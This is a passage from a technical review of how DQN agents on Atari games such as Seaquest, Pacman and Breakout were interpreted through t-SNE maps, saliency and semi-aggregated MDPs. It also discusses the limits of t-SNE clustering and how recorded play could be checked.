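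In another refuelling cluster, however, the agent surfaced before its oxygen ran low. As in Breakout, the game's rules explain some of the structure, because the submarine can refuel only at the surface. Waiting until oxygen is low is better evidence of learned behaviour.

It is less clear why divers did not raise the predicted values. The conference version attributes this to the long delay before the reward and to reward clipping, which shrinks the six-diver bonus. But clipping can affect an agent only if it receives the bonus in training, and this agent never came close to earning it in the recorded games. Discounting partly explains the result, because a diver helps the submarine survive once its current oxygen runs out, and rewards that far ahead count for almost nothing when the tank is full. But the group also found no rise in value near refuelling, when the benefit was only moments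 away.

Zahavy and colleagues based a stronger claim on saliency maps of three Seaquest screens with divers in the water. In one, the map highlights a diver and the agent shoots at it, which they interpret as the agent mistaking the diver for an enemy. In another, the map highlights both a diver and an enemy, and in the third it does not highlight the diver. One reviewer could not tell the divers from the enemies in the images.

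Atrey and colleagues later used the sentence about the misunderstood diver as an example of an unfalsifiable claim, because it is unclear what observation would rule out a misunderstanding. They had collected 46 claims that 11 papers based on saliency maps, and found more direct experimental support for only three. A researcher could test a narrower version of the diver claim by replacing a diver with an enemy in otherwise identical frames and comparing the Q-values for firing.

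One of the three supported claims also concerns Seaquest. Atrey and colleagues quote Rupprecht and colleagues (2018), who generated screens that maximise the Q-value of each action for a trained agent. Many of these screens showed almost no oxygen, even for actions other than going up. They then let the agent play and found that it died mostly from suffocation rather than collisions. Their agent was not the Technion network, but the result shows how a suspicion drawn from a network's internals can lead to a simple check of its behaviour.

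The Seaquest network played far worse than human experts, even though its map had clusters and an option too. Grouping states is therefore clearly not enough for good play, though it may be necessary. This also weakens the more general conclusion by Zahavy and colleagues that DQN succeeds because it groups states, which would let it learn a specific policy for each region.

### Pacman

In Pacman, the player collects bricks in a maze while being chased by two ghosts. An ordinary brick is worth 1 point. The bonus brick in each corner is worth 5 points and briefly makes the ghosts vulnerable and unable to kill the player. A bonus box worth 100 points occasionally appears.

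The clusters separated states by value and by how many bricks were left. When Zahavy and colleagues looked at the screens, they found that each cluster had its own pattern of remaining bricks and its own part of the maze. The agent starts in cluster 1 and visits the corners in a fixed order:

- bottom left, in cluster 2;
- top right, in cluster 4, after crossing the maze in cluster 3;
- bottom right, in cluster 5;
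- top left, in cluster 6.

Clusters 7 and 9 contain the ends of episodes. In cluster 8, very few bricks are left and the agent hides from the ghosts in the top-left corner. The authors concluded that the agent had learned a policy based on location for collecting the bonus bricks while avoiding the ghosts.

The best evidence for the fixed order is a histogram of when the agent took each bonus brick. The times fall into narrow ranges, and this result does not depend on the map. The order of the clusters is weaker evidence, because the number of bricks can only fall during a level. It is also unclear why the agent goes to the corners. Reward clipping makes a bonus brick worth 1 in training, the same as any other brick, so if the agent was aiming for the bonus bricks, it was probably because they make the ghosts vulnerable. However, the agent has to visit all four corners anyway to clear the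 maze.

Annasamy and Sycara (2019), as quoted by Atrey and colleagues, suspected from their visualisations that an agent had memorised positions in Ms. Pac-Man. To test this, they placed an extra pellet right beside a path the agent had followed in training. The agent left the pellet uneaten and carried on with the actions it had learned. Zahavy and colleagues did not run a similar test, so their Pacman agent may have responded to the bricks in front of it or simply repeated a route that had worked.

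States in which the bonus box was visible formed cluster 10, so the network evidently distinguished them, but it gave them low values. In the preprint of February 2016, Zahavy and colleagues wrote that the agent had not yet learned the right value function. An ICML reviewer asked whether they had used standard DQN, which clips rewards, since the size of a reward would hardly matter with clipping. The group attributed the low values to clipping in the conference version of June 2016 and repeated this explanation in the merged version of 2017.

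Clipping reduces the reward for the box from 100 to 1, so a detour to the box that makes the agent miss two ordinary bricks lowers its training reward even though it raises the game score. A network that ignores the box can therefore be predicting its training reward correctly. Clipping explains why the box adds so little to the value of a state, but not why these states rank below others. The number of bricks left or the position of the ghosts could explain the lower ranking.

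The obvious way to test the explanation is to train an agent without clipping. The Technion group did not do this, but DeepMind researchers had already tried it with a related agent in Ms. Pac-Man, where a single ghost can be worth 1,600 points. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, replaced clipping with a method called Pop-Art. It tracks the mean μ and spread σ of the training targets and trains the network on (y − μ)/σ, so that very large rewards do not upset the learning. Whenever μ and σ change, it also adjusts the last layer:

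w_new = (σ / σ_new) · w

b_new = (σ·b + μ − μ_new) / σ_new

These changes leave the Q-values for every state exactly as they were and alter only the scale used for learning. The agent trained this way learned to hunt ghosts, whereas the one trained with clipped rewards did not prefer them to pellets. Van Hasselt and colleagues explain that clipping leads an agent to maximise how often it is rewarded rather than its total reward. Their result makes the Technion explanation for the bonus box more credible, though it comes from a different game and concerns behaviour rather than the values of states on a map.

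### Initial and terminal states

The Technion group also used its maps to check how the network handled the first and last states of an episode, which DQN treats specially. The terminal states clustered in one zone of the map, which the researchers considered a success. Initial states also had zones of their own, but Zahavy and colleagues judged that the network predicted the wrong values for them.

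They proposed filling the gaps in the first inputs with copies of the first frame instead of zeros. A reviewer asked how they could tell that the predicted values were wrong and why copying would work better. The published paper answers neither question, and the merged version repeats the proposal without testing it. Checking the values would require little more than adding up the discounted, clipped rewards the agent collected after each start and comparing the total with the prediction.

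The practical effect is probably small. Each input contains four frames, so zeros can appear only in the first three inputs of an episode, which cover about a fifth of a second. Such unusual inputs unsurprisingly form separate groups. A wrong prediction for one of them could slightly affect training through the targets, but it leaves nearly all of the agent's decisions unchanged.

The preprint also proposed a new rule for the end of an episode, setting the target to zero if the next state is terminal. One reviewer asked whether DQN already did this. The standard rule leaves out all future reward at that point but keeps the reward from the last action, which the proposed rule would discard. The conference version drops the proposal and gives the standard rule.

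### Score digits

Some Atari games repeat the same screen after the player clears it, with only the displayed score changed. Zahavy and colleagues suspected that a network could rely so much on the score that it would fail to recognise the repeated screen. In Breakout, their example, the best networks of the time scored about 450 of a possible 896 points, barely more than the 448 for clearing one screen. Saliency maps for several games highlighted the score digits, and the group concluded that DQN bases its predictions partly on those digits.

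A network playing Breakout could learn to rely on the score digits because, on the first screen, they give a running total of the bricks destroyed, which is also visible in the wall. Relying on them does no harm there. On the second screen, a full wall appears beside a score of 448, a combination the network has rarely or never encountered, so relying on the digits could make it play worse. But the agent also had trouble hitting the last few bricks of the first screen, so it may have had little practice on the second. Either problem could explain a score of about 450.

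The preprint included further evidence from Seaquest. When the score grew from three digits to four, a long arrow connected the two successive states on the three-dimensional map, and states with different numbers of digits occupied different zones. A reviewer noticed that a pink object had vanished from the screen at the same moment and asked how the authors knew that the digit was responsible. Changing only the digits in one frame would have answered the question. The conference version omits both the example and the preprint's statement that the analysis had discovered overfitting to specific pixels, but it keeps the saliency maps and the claim based on them.

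Later work gives some reason to distrust those saliency maps. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared several saliency methods using 50 agents on modified versions of Pong. Gradient-based methods, like the Technion's, put more weight on the agent's score than layer-wise relevance propagation did. The suggested reason is that blur can spread some of the paddle's saliency onto the score digits when the paddle moves near the top wall, where the score is displayed.

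Changing the score directly is a better test, and Atrey and colleagues did this in Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. They changed it in four ways while their A2C agent played:

- resetting it to zero every 5 to 20 steps;
- replacing it with a random number at similar intervals;
- holding it fixed for the whole game;
- starting it at 3,000 and counting down.

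All four changes affected the reward the agent collected, typically because it died early, so the digits did influence its play. However, the saliency of the score followed almost the same course in every version. For the object-based maps, the correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward was at most 0.27. The experiment supports the Technion researchers' suspicion that score digits can matter, but it undermines the use of saliency to judge how much.

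Zahavy and colleagues proposed training an agent without the score pixels as a remedy, but left that experiment to others. The reviewer who had raised reward clipping would have preferred that they test this and the paper's other suggestions, including a separate control rule for each cluster.

*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) also removed the score, but to study models that learn to predict reward rather than agents that choose actions. In Seaquest, where the score display updates immediately, a model can predict reward by detecting a change in the score pixels, without recognizing the digits. In Breakout, the model responded to the ball instead. The paper recommends hiding the score when testing reward learning on Atari games. How useful the digits are to a network therefore depends on the game and on what the network has to predict.

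The closest test of the proposed remedy comes from Sonic the Hedgehog, a platform game. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 47 levels, rewarding them for moving forward, and tested them on levels they had not seen. The scoreboard, which includes a timer, was so closely tied to progress that an agent could reach the training goal of 5,000 reward with nothing else in view. Covering it with a black rectangle during training improved the results on unseen levels:

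| Network | Test reward with scoreboard | Test reward without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| NatureCNN | 1,052 | 1,141 | 8% |
| IMPALA | 1,130 | 1,250 | 11% |

Both gains are at least twice the standard deviation between training runs, which was about 40. NatureCNN is named after the network in DeepMind's *Nature* paper, so its result is especially relevant to DQN. Hiding the score could have quite a different effect in Breakout. Hiding the scoreboard cannot help an agent with the new layouts in new Sonic levels, but Breakout's second wall is identical to the first. Without the score, the network would receive the same input on both screens and would have to play them the same way.

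## How far the clusters on a map can be trusted

The interpretations of Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman all start from groups of points separated by gaps. A gap may mean that the network represents two kinds of state differently, but t-SNE can also exaggerate a slight difference, and long runs of nearly identical frames in a recording of play may form their own groups. Several mathematical results and experiments help distinguish these cases, although most concern biological or synthetic data rather than games.

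### When t-SNE provably separates clusters

The proof by Linderman and Steinerberger that clusters contract during early exaggeration defines a cluster through the neighbour probabilities p_ij. In a data set of n points, any two members of a cluster with m points must satisfy:

p_ij ≥ 1 / (10·n·m)

With suitable settings, such a cluster shrinks to a ball on the map, and the ball is smaller when the cluster's members share less probability with other clusters. The proof does not rule out two clusters landing in the same place, but this is extremely unlikely when the starting positions are random.

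Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, dealt with that possibility by tracking the centre of each cluster. They call a cluster visible if its points are at most half as far from one another on the map as they are from points outside it. Let D be a squared distance within which every point finds at least 51% of its own cluster. The theorem requires a number γ for which two conditions hold:

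- within a cluster, every squared distance is at least D / (1 + γ);
- between clusters, every squared distance is at least (1 + γ·log n) times the larger of the two clusters' D.

With suitable settings, early exaggeration alone then makes every cluster visible with at least 99% probability. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the centres of round Gaussian clusters in d dimensions need to be only about d^(1/4) apart. Each cluster's radius grows as d^(1/2), so t-SNE can separate clusters that overlap a good deal.

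Neither guarantee covers the Technion maps. Suppose the 120,000 states formed 20 equal clusters of 6,000. Each cluster would contain about 18 million pairs of states, but the Barnes-Hut program keeps only 90 neighbours per state, so at most 540,000 of those pairs would have a p_ij above zero. At least 97% of the pairs would therefore break Linderman and Steinerberger's condition. Arora and colleagues also remark that a sensible perplexity is roughly the expected cluster size, which would be 6,000 here, but the maps used 30.

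Near-duplicate frames make the other theorem's conditions hard to meet. If the typical distance within a cluster is 1 and two successive frames are 0.1 apart, the first condition requires γ to be at least 99. With natural logarithms, the second condition then requires different clusters to be about 34 times as far apart as typical members of the same cluster.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a map can be accurate even when the data don't meet them. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, checked how often real data meet them. In COIL20 and DIGITS, two image collections commonly used to test t-SNE, 23% and 48% of the pairs within clusters violated Linderman and Steinerberger's condition. Some pairs in the handwritten digits from Linderman and Steinerberger's own paper also violated it. The separation condition of Arora and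 colleagues failed on all seven data sets tested, for every γ between 10^(−10) and 10^10. The theorems help to explain why t-SNE can work, but they rarely apply to a particular map.

### One map from strong or weak clusters

Both guarantees start with clustered data and conclude that the map will show clusters. Anyone looking at a DQN map has to reason in the other direction, and Bergam and colleagues proved that this fails for the strength of the clusters. They measured strength with the silhouette score. For a point i it is:

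S(i) = (b_i − a_i) / max(a_i, b_i)

Here a_i is the average distance from point i to the other members of its cluster, and b_i is the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The score runs from −1 to 1. A score near 1 means a tight, well-separated cluster, 0 means no separation, and a negative score means the point is closer to another cluster than to its own. The score of the whole data set is the average over all points.

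Bergam and colleagues can take any data set with a positive silhouette score and construct an "impostor" with the same clusters and a score as close to zero as they like. t-SNE can produce exactly the same maps from both data sets, at every perplexity. Even a map with a perfect silhouette score of 1 can come from data with almost no separation between clusters.

The cause is the property described earlier, that adding a constant to every squared distance leaves the neighbour probabilities unchanged. Suppose a state is at distance 1 from the rest of its cluster and at distance 3 from the nearest other cluster, and add 100 to both squared distances:

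| | Original | After adding 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to own cluster | 1 | 10.05 |
| Distance to other cluster | 3 | 10.44 |
| Difference between squared distances | 8 | 8 |
| Ratio of affinities, at width 1 | 54.6 to 1 | 54.6 to 1 |
| Silhouette score | 0.67 | 0.04 |

The perplexity search settles on the same width as before, and the algorithm has no way of telling the two cases apart.

Bergam and colleagues demonstrated this on measurements of 2,638 blood cells in 50 dimensions. The impostor data kept the order of the distances, so each cell had the same nearest neighbours, but the clusters were far less separated. The maps of the real and impostor data were still hard to tell apart. A map can therefore show correctly which states are neighbours without showing how much closer they are to one another than to other states. This matters for DQN because the actual distance between two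 states' activations limits how much their Q-values can differ. A wide gap on the map is thus weak evidence that the network values the states on either side differently.

However, DQN activations cannot form an exact impostor. Adding a constant to all the squared distances between n points produces points that need n − 1 dimensions. A Technion map would need 119,999, but the last hidden layer has only 512. An approximate impostor is possible because independent Gaussian noise in many dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance. In 500 dimensions, noise that adds 20 on average varies by only about 1.3 from pair to pair, and would lower the score in the example from 0.67 to about 0.15. Noise that adds 100 varies by about 6, nearly as much as the difference of 8 that separates the clusters, so it would also blur the map.

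The Technion group's PCA step can remove some of this noise, and it breaks the exact equivalence between the two maps. But when Bergam and colleagues tested PCA on 1,000 points from two Gaussian clusters, they still got similar maps from data with very different silhouette scores.

### Small changes, added points and outliers

Bergam and colleagues also proved a converse result, that almost identical data can produce different maps. For any two maps with the same number of points that t-SNE could produce, there are two data sets that lead to them and whose corresponding squared distances differ by an arbitrarily small percentage. In a demonstration with 200 points, changes of about 1% produced strikingly different maps.

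The proof uses points that are all almost equally far apart, which is common in data that vary independently in very many dimensions. Recordings of play are probably different, since a frame is much closer to the next frame than to one from another part of the game. One could measure how far a given recording is from the proof's case, where the clusters may be unreliable, by computing the ratio of large to small distances among the activations.

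A single extra point can also hide the clusters in a map. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated them cleanly. When they added one point at the mean of the data, the clusters disappeared from the map. In so many dimensions, the added point was closer to most of the others than they were to one another, so it took up much of their neighbour probability. The effect persisted with 5,000 points. It took more added points to disrupt a map of 2,225 BBC news articles, each converted to 1,024 numbers. Adding 220 points chosen to link different topics could halve the map's silhouette score.

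This attack should be harder on a DQN map, because nearly every state already has very close neighbours just before and after it. A screen that resembles many different situations could still have a similar effect, though nobody put such screens in the recordings on purpose.

t-SNE can also hide outliers. Bergam and colleagues measure how extreme an outlier is by dividing the gap between it and the other points by the diameter of those other points, or by 1 if the diameter is smaller. On any finished t-SNE map with many points, this number is at most about 3.3, however extreme the outlier was in the data, and in practice it was seldom above 0.2. This happens because t-SNE gives each point a minimum total probability, which pulls an outlier towards the others. In a sample of 5,050 financial records that included 50 frauds, t-SNE mixed the frauds with the ordinary records, while a plot of the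 first two principal components kept most of them apart.

For a DQN, the outliers might be the states in which the network behaves most unusually, such as a screen that rarely appeared in training. If t-SNE places such a state at the edge of an ordinary cluster, that doesn't show that the network treats the state as ordinary.

### Clusters that t-SNE hides

t-SNE can also miss clusters that are really there. Yang and colleagues collected five data sets whose neighbour probabilities had a clear cluster structure. When they sorted the points by cluster, the high probabilities fell into blocks, with few between one block and another. t-SNE showed none of the main clusters, even after 10,000 iterations.

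One of the five data sets, with 126,701 samples from ten engines mapped at a perplexity of 30, is close to a Technion map in size and settings. Its t-SNE map looked like a single diamond made up of many small groups. For this data set and two others, Yang and colleagues tried perplexities from 10 to 150, changed the shape of the Student-t curve and used better optimisation algorithms, but the main clusters still did not appear. Another method, Stochastic Cluster Embedding, did show them. Its maps scored worse than the t-SNE maps on t-SNE's own objective, so the fault lay in the objective that t-SNE minimises, and running it for longer would not have helped.

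Small groups on a DQN map may be fragments of a larger group that the network represents. This could be why the label for refuelling before an episode appears in four places on the Seaquest map. For the same reason, a map without clear clusters would be poor evidence that a network fails to group its states.

### The dispute over reading t-SNE maps

Biologists have argued about these problems more than anyone else, because t-SNE maps of single cells are common in their field. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) argued that such maps can suggest clusters and connections that are arbitrary distortions, and that the maps are of limited use even for exploring data. To make the point, they trained a network to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant. By their measures, the elephant preserved the distances and spreads in the original data about as well as t-SNE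 did.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced these results but objected to the measures because t-SNE does not try to preserve distances. They looked at each cell's ten nearest neighbours instead. On maps made with t-SNE or a related method, UMAP, these neighbours predicted the cell's type correctly more than 90% of the time, compared with less than 62% for the elephant and for PCA. The t-SNE and UMAP maps preserved only between 15% and 40% of the exact neighbours, but the elephant and PCA preserved less than 5%. The cell types came from earlier clustering of the same data, which could have favoured t-SNE, but simulated cells with known types led to the same conclusion.

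The two sides disagree less about what a map can prove. Lause and colleagues recommend using t-SNE to form hypotheses, which researchers should then check in the original data, and advise against using two-dimensional maps for further calculations. The review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, which Kobak also co-wrote, likewise recommends clustering the higher-dimensional data and using the map only to explore and communicate. By this standard, analyzing the DQN maps by hand is a reasonable way to find hypotheses, but later using map coordinates to define clusters for a SAMDP is not recommended.

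The distances between clusters are the part of a map that people most often read too much into. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that it was still common to treat them as real distances in the data. But they can change from one sample of the same data to another. In the paper on *Cytofkit*, a software package for cell measurements, the developers drew three samples of 10,000 cells from the same data and mapped each one. Two of the clusters were close together on the first and third maps but far apart on the second.

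Researchers also disagree about whether t-SNE should preserve the separation between clusters. Lause and colleagues found that cell types had a much higher silhouette score on the map than in the original data. They suggest that the original distances suffer from the data having too many dimensions, so preserving them may be undesirable. Bergam and colleagues accept that ignoring a shared constant may help to filter out noise. In a DQN, variation that the output layer discards would be noise for choosing actions. A tighter cluster on the map could therefore reflect what matters for play better than the raw distances do, but t-SNE doesn't use the output weights, so it can't distinguish this variation from the rest.

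### Why recorded play is a special case

A DQN map shows states from a few hours of continuous play, unlike a biologist's map, which usually shows many separate cells. Zahavy and colleagues acknowledge that game states violate the assumption, typical of clustering algorithms, that samples are independent. This dependence between states may also affect the map itself, before any clustering.

At a perplexity of 30, a state's nearest neighbours may be mostly the moments just before and after it. If so, t-SNE will tend to keep each short stretch of play together, whatever the network has learned. A long stretch resembles a curve through activation space, and t-SNE can map curves badly. When Linderman and Steinerberger ran it with standard settings on points along a straight line, parts of the line became interlocked early on and the later steps could not untangle them. A smooth passage of play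 could break up in a similar way on a game map and look like several clusters.

Repeated play could cause gaps too. Suppose a ball in Breakout follows the same three-second path 100 times, and the network sees exactly the same 45 inputs each time. Every state then has 99 identical copies, which is more than a perplexity of 30, so t-SNE gives the copies all the neighbour probability and gives none to the moments just before and after. The path would break into 45 separate clumps, although nothing in the network divides it at those points. Real repetitions are less exact, because an agent that picks an action at random 5% of the time has about a 21% chance of going two seconds without doing so. It can still return to nearly the same path after a random action.

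The published maps offer some support for this argument. The Breakout agent got stuck in a repeating path near the end of a screen. The Pacman agent followed a regular route to the bonus bricks, so different episodes probably contain many similar frames. Shared pixels could explain other groups, such as the Seaquest screens where the submarine turns black and white.

Other findings are harder to explain this way. On DeepMind's Space Invaders map, some screens with different bunkers were close together, which suggests that more than raw appearance was involved. In Seaquest, states with a diver on board had their own region even though the diver changes only a few pixels. But the agent carries a diver for many consecutive frames, so this region might also consist of a few long stretches of play. Counting the separate pick-ups in the region would help settle this.

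Researchers who simulate molecules face a similar problem, because their data also consist of successive frames. *Time-Lagged t-Distributed Stochastic Neighbor Embedding (t-SNE) of Molecular Simulation Trajectories* (2020) recommends caution in using t-SNE before clustering and warns that a badly chosen perplexity can create artificial clusters. It describes visualisation as the method's main advantage. These warnings make the worry about game maps more plausible, but they are not direct evidence that the Technion clusters are artificial.

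### Checks on a map

The most direct check uses the order of visits, which the Technion group recorded. For each state, a researcher can find the 30 nearest neighbours in the activations and calculate what share of them occurred within two seconds of it. If time had no influence, the share would be about 0.05%, since only 60 of the 120,000 states lie that close. A share near 100% would mean that the map mostly reflects which states followed one another in play. The researcher could then exclude neighbours from the same few seconds and run t-SNE again. It also helps to count the episodes and separate visits in each cluster. A cluster with states from 50 episodes is better evidence of a general category than an equally large cluster from two.

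Running t-SNE with several random seeds and perplexities shows which groups depend on arbitrary choices. It is better to cluster each map and compare the memberships than to compare the pictures by eye, because clusters can move around without changing their members. The memberships can be compared with adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 for unrelated groupings and 1 for identical ones. The perplexities should include values well above 30, such as 300, which would require the program to keep 900 neighbours per state. *Visualizing stability* presents a related method for seeing how a map would change if the input were slightly noisy.

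But a group that survives all these runs can still be weakly separated, because an impostor data set has the same maps as the original at every perplexity. Computing the silhouette score of the map's clusters on the original 512 activations tests for this. A random sample of a few thousand states gives a good estimate without comparing every pair. A low score does not prove that the clusters are weakly separated, because long, curved groups can score badly even when there is a clear gap between them, and a stretch of play may have this shape.

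A useful second measure is the share of each state's nearest neighbours that the map preserves. Unlike the test with cell types, it needs no labels. *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* similarly compares each point's neighbours on the map with its neighbours in the original data, which can identify the least trustworthy parts of a map. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* offers software that shows where a map stretches or compresses distances.

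These tests compare the map with the activations, but they can't show whether training produced the groups. Two controls can help with that. One is to feed the same 120,000 inputs to a network with the same layers but random weights, and map its last hidden layer with the same settings. The other is to map the pixels directly, using 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers per state. Both controls use the same stretches of play as the original map, so any group that appears on all three maps probably comes from the game's appearance or the order of the frames. If states with a diver on board form a group only on the trained network's map, learning is a much better explanation. Neither control requires training, so they take little extra work.

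Finally, a proposed cluster should fit episodes that weren't used to find it. The researcher has to hold out whole episodes, because most states held out at random would have a near-copy one fifteenth of a second away in the data used to draw the clusters, and the test would look far too successful. t-SNE can't add new points to an existing map, but the researcher can assign each held-out state to the cluster of its nearest neighbours, measured by the 512 activations. The held-out states should then fit the cluster's description, such as low oxygen or an open tunnel. Episodes from the same agent may still repeat its usual routes, so a stricter test would include games that start with random moves, or human play like the half hour that DeepMind added to its second map.

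## Building a semi-aggregated MDP from the clusters

The hand-drawn clusters and arrows show roughly where the agent goes, but not how often it moves from one cluster to another, how long it stays in each or how much reward it collects on the way. The Technion group measured these with the semi-aggregated MDP (SAMDP), a model with about 20 states. Each state is a cluster that an algorithm finds on the map, and each action is a skill, which is whatever the agent does between entering one cluster and reaching another. The SAMDP both lengthens the actions and merges the states, combining two older ways of shrinking an MDP.

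### Longer actions: the semi-MDP

A semi-Markov decision process (semi-MDP) keeps every state of the original MDP but replaces single actions with options. Sutton and colleagues proved that an MDP becomes a semi-MDP when the agent chooses only among a fixed set of options and follows each one to its end. The Technion papers call these options skills. If option o starts in state s and lasts k steps, its expected reward is:

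R(s,o) = E[ r_1 + γ·r_2 + … + γ^(k−1)·r_k ]

Here r_1 is the reward for the first step of the option, r_2 the reward for the second, and so on. Another formula describes where the option ends:

P(s′|s,o) = Σ_k γ^k · p(s′,k)

The term p(s′,k) is the probability that the option ends in state s′ after exactly k steps. The factor γ^k discounts this probability for the delay, so an option that takes longer to reach the same state gets a lower number.

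Sutton and colleagues showed the benefit on a grid of four rooms connected by hallways. With single actions, their planning algorithm worked outwards from the goal, getting accurate values for one more ring of cells each round. They then gave it eight options, each leading from anywhere in a room to one of that room's two hallways. With the goal in a hallway, the algorithm had accurate values for the adjacent rooms after one round and for the whole grid after two.

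A semi-MDP is harder to apply to a DQN. It assumes that the agent picks an option and follows it until it ends. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) calls this scheme call-and-return. A DQN instead chooses an action 15 times per second and has no options to list. A semi-MDP also doesn't reduce the number of states, so a graph of the recorded play could have up to 120,000 nodes.

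### Merged states: the aggregated MDP

An aggregated MDP keeps the single actions and replaces the states with clusters. The probability of moving from cluster c to cluster c′ after action a is a weighted average over the states in c:

P(c′|c,a) = Σ_(s in c) w(s) · Σ_(s′ in c′) P(s′|s,a)

The weights w(s) add up to 1 within each cluster. Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026) give this definition in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* and point out that different weights give different models of the same task. For a recording of play, the natural weight for a state is its share of the agent's visits to the cluster.

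Merging states can also destroy the Markov property. In an example by Vereecken and colleagues, action a leads from state 1 to state 2a, and action b leads from state 1 to state 2b. If the agent then takes action a, it goes from 2a to state 3 but from 2b to state 4. Once 2a and 2b are merged, action a leads from the merged state to state 3 with probability 1 if the previous action was a, and 0 if it was b. With equal weights, the merged model gives a probability of one half, which is wrong in both cases. The reward also depends on the previous action, since it is 0 after one history and 1 after the other.

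An aggregated MDP still moves in single steps. If the agent spends two seconds in a cluster, the visit appears in the model as 29 moves from the cluster to itself and one move out.

The SAMDP merges the states and lengthens the actions:

| Model | States | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| MDP | individual game states | single actions |
| Semi-MDP | individual game states | skills |
| Aggregated MDP | clusters | single actions |
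| SAMDP | clusters | skills |

Earlier work had combined the two ideas. *Hierarchical Solution of Markov Decision Processes using Macro-actions* (1998) describes an abstract MDP that uses only macro-actions, another name for options. Each macro-action is a policy for one region of the original task, and the abstract model keeps only the states on the boundaries between regions. The method generates macro-actions to solve a task faster. A SAMDP instead describes an agent that has already learned to play, so its clusters and skills must be inferred from the recording of its play.

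### A maze with overlapping routes

Zahavy and colleagues used a small gridworld to introduce the SAMDP. The agent starts at a marked cell, walks to a green ball and returns. Its state is (x, y, b), where x and y are its coordinates and b is 0 before it reaches the ball and 1 afterwards. The routes out and back overlap, so the agent passes through some cells twice.

The group drew this agent's behaviour with all four models. The MDP graph has so many nodes that the skills are hard to make out. Colouring the arrows by skill makes the behaviour clearer in the semi-MDP graph, but the researchers could do this only because they had trained the agent to use explicit skills. The aggregated MDP has few nodes, but each cluster on the shared part of the route contains states from both journeys, so the arrows do not match the skills.

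Before building the SAMDP, the group changed the coordinates:

φ(x,y) = (x, y) if b = 0

φ(x,y) = (2L − x, y) if b = 1

L is the width of the maze. The formula places a mirror image of the maze beside the original and moves the return journey into it. If L is 10, the cell (3,4) stays at (3,4) on the way out but becomes (17,4) on the way back. After this change, the clusters match the skills, and the arrows between clusters show what the agent does.

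Simply using b as a third coordinate would have had much less effect. The two visits to the same cell would be only 1 apart, no farther than two neighbouring cells, so a clustering algorithm would probably still merge them. The relevant fact has to make a large difference to the distances, not just be present in the representation.

The researchers designed φ by hand, knowing that b was the important variable. The example therefore shows what a SAMDP can do with a good representation, but gives no evidence that DQN learns one. The closest parallel on the Atari maps is in Seaquest, where states with a diver on board form a separate region.

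### Three numbers for each game state

For the Atari games, the clustering algorithm receives each state's two map coordinates and its value. In the merged paper of 2017, Zahavy and colleagues normalised each of these numbers by subtracting its mean over all states and dividing by its standard deviation. Otherwise the number with the widest range would dominate the distances between states. If the standard deviation were 30 for a map coordinate and 2 for the value, a difference of one standard deviation would add 900 to the squared distance for the coordinate and 4 for the value.

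The group also tried other ways of normalising, and tried clustering the activations directly. They chose the three numbers because the method was fast and they liked the results. Any distortion in the t-SNE map therefore carries over to the clusters, which clustering the activations would have avoided.

Because the clustering includes the value, two states at the same place on the map can end up in different clusters if their values differ enough. States within a cluster also tend to have similar values for this reason, so that similarity is not a finding about the network. As in the Pong rally, the value doesn't show how the Q-values of the individual actions compare.

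### Time-aware k-means

The standard k-means algorithm divides points into K clusters, each with a centre. It starts with K provisional centres and assigns every point to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the mean of its points and repeats both steps until the assignments settle. The aim is to make this sum small:

Σ_i Σ_(x in C_i) ‖x − μ_i‖²

C_i is the set of points in cluster i, and μ_i is its centre. The order of the points does not affect the result. This is a drawback for recorded play, because a passage near the boundary between two clusters can switch between them several times a second, and each switch would count as a new skill. Ben Zrihem and colleagues report that ordinary clustering produced models too complicated to analyse.

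The Technion group therefore changed the assignment step. To assign the state at time t, the new version also looks at the w states before it and the w states after it in the same episode. It picks the centre with the smallest total:

D_i(t) = Σ_(j = t−w to t+w) ‖x_j − μ_i‖²

Suppose there are two centres, at 0 and 10, and three successive states lie at 2, 6 and 3. Plain k-means assigns the middle state to centre 10, because 6 is closer to 10 than to 0. With a window of w = 1, the algorithm adds up the squared distances for all three states:

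| State | Squared distance to centre 0 | Squared distance to centre 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 64 |
| 6 | 36 | 16 |
| 3 | 9 | 49 |
| Total | 49 | 129 |

The total is smaller for centre 0, so the middle state joins the same cluster as its neighbours.

A little algebra shows what the new rule does in general:

D_i(t) = (2w + 1) · ‖m_t − μ_i‖² + a constant

Here m_t is the average position of the states in the window, and the constant is the same for every centre. The rule therefore assigns each state according to a moving average of the recording. In the example the average is 3.67, which is closer to 0 than to 10.

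Smoothing removes brief visits as well as noise. If play moves from centre 0 to centre 10 and then returns, the algorithm registers the visit only if it lasts more than w steps. The Technion group tried windows from 1 to 7. At w = 7, the algorithm misses a visit of seven steps, or almost half a second. In Breakout, a ball can hit the paddle and change direction in less time than that. The window also makes cluster assignments consistent over time even if the activations are not, so long visits to a cluster are partly a product of the method.

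Ben Zrihem and colleagues used 20 clusters and a window of 2, which averages over five states, or a third of a second. K-means can give different results from different starting centres, so they ran it 160 times and kept the model with the most predictable transitions.

Baram and colleagues describe two other ways of taking time into account. Both use the entropy of the model, which measures how unpredictable its transitions are:

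e = −Σ_i |C_i| · Σ_j P_ij · log P_ij

|C_i| is the number of states in cluster i, and P_ij is the probability that the agent moves from cluster i to cluster j. A cluster that always leads to the same next cluster adds nothing to the entropy. One with two equally likely exits adds log 2, or about 0.69, for each of its states.

Entropy-regularised k-means assigns a state x to the cluster with the smallest value of:

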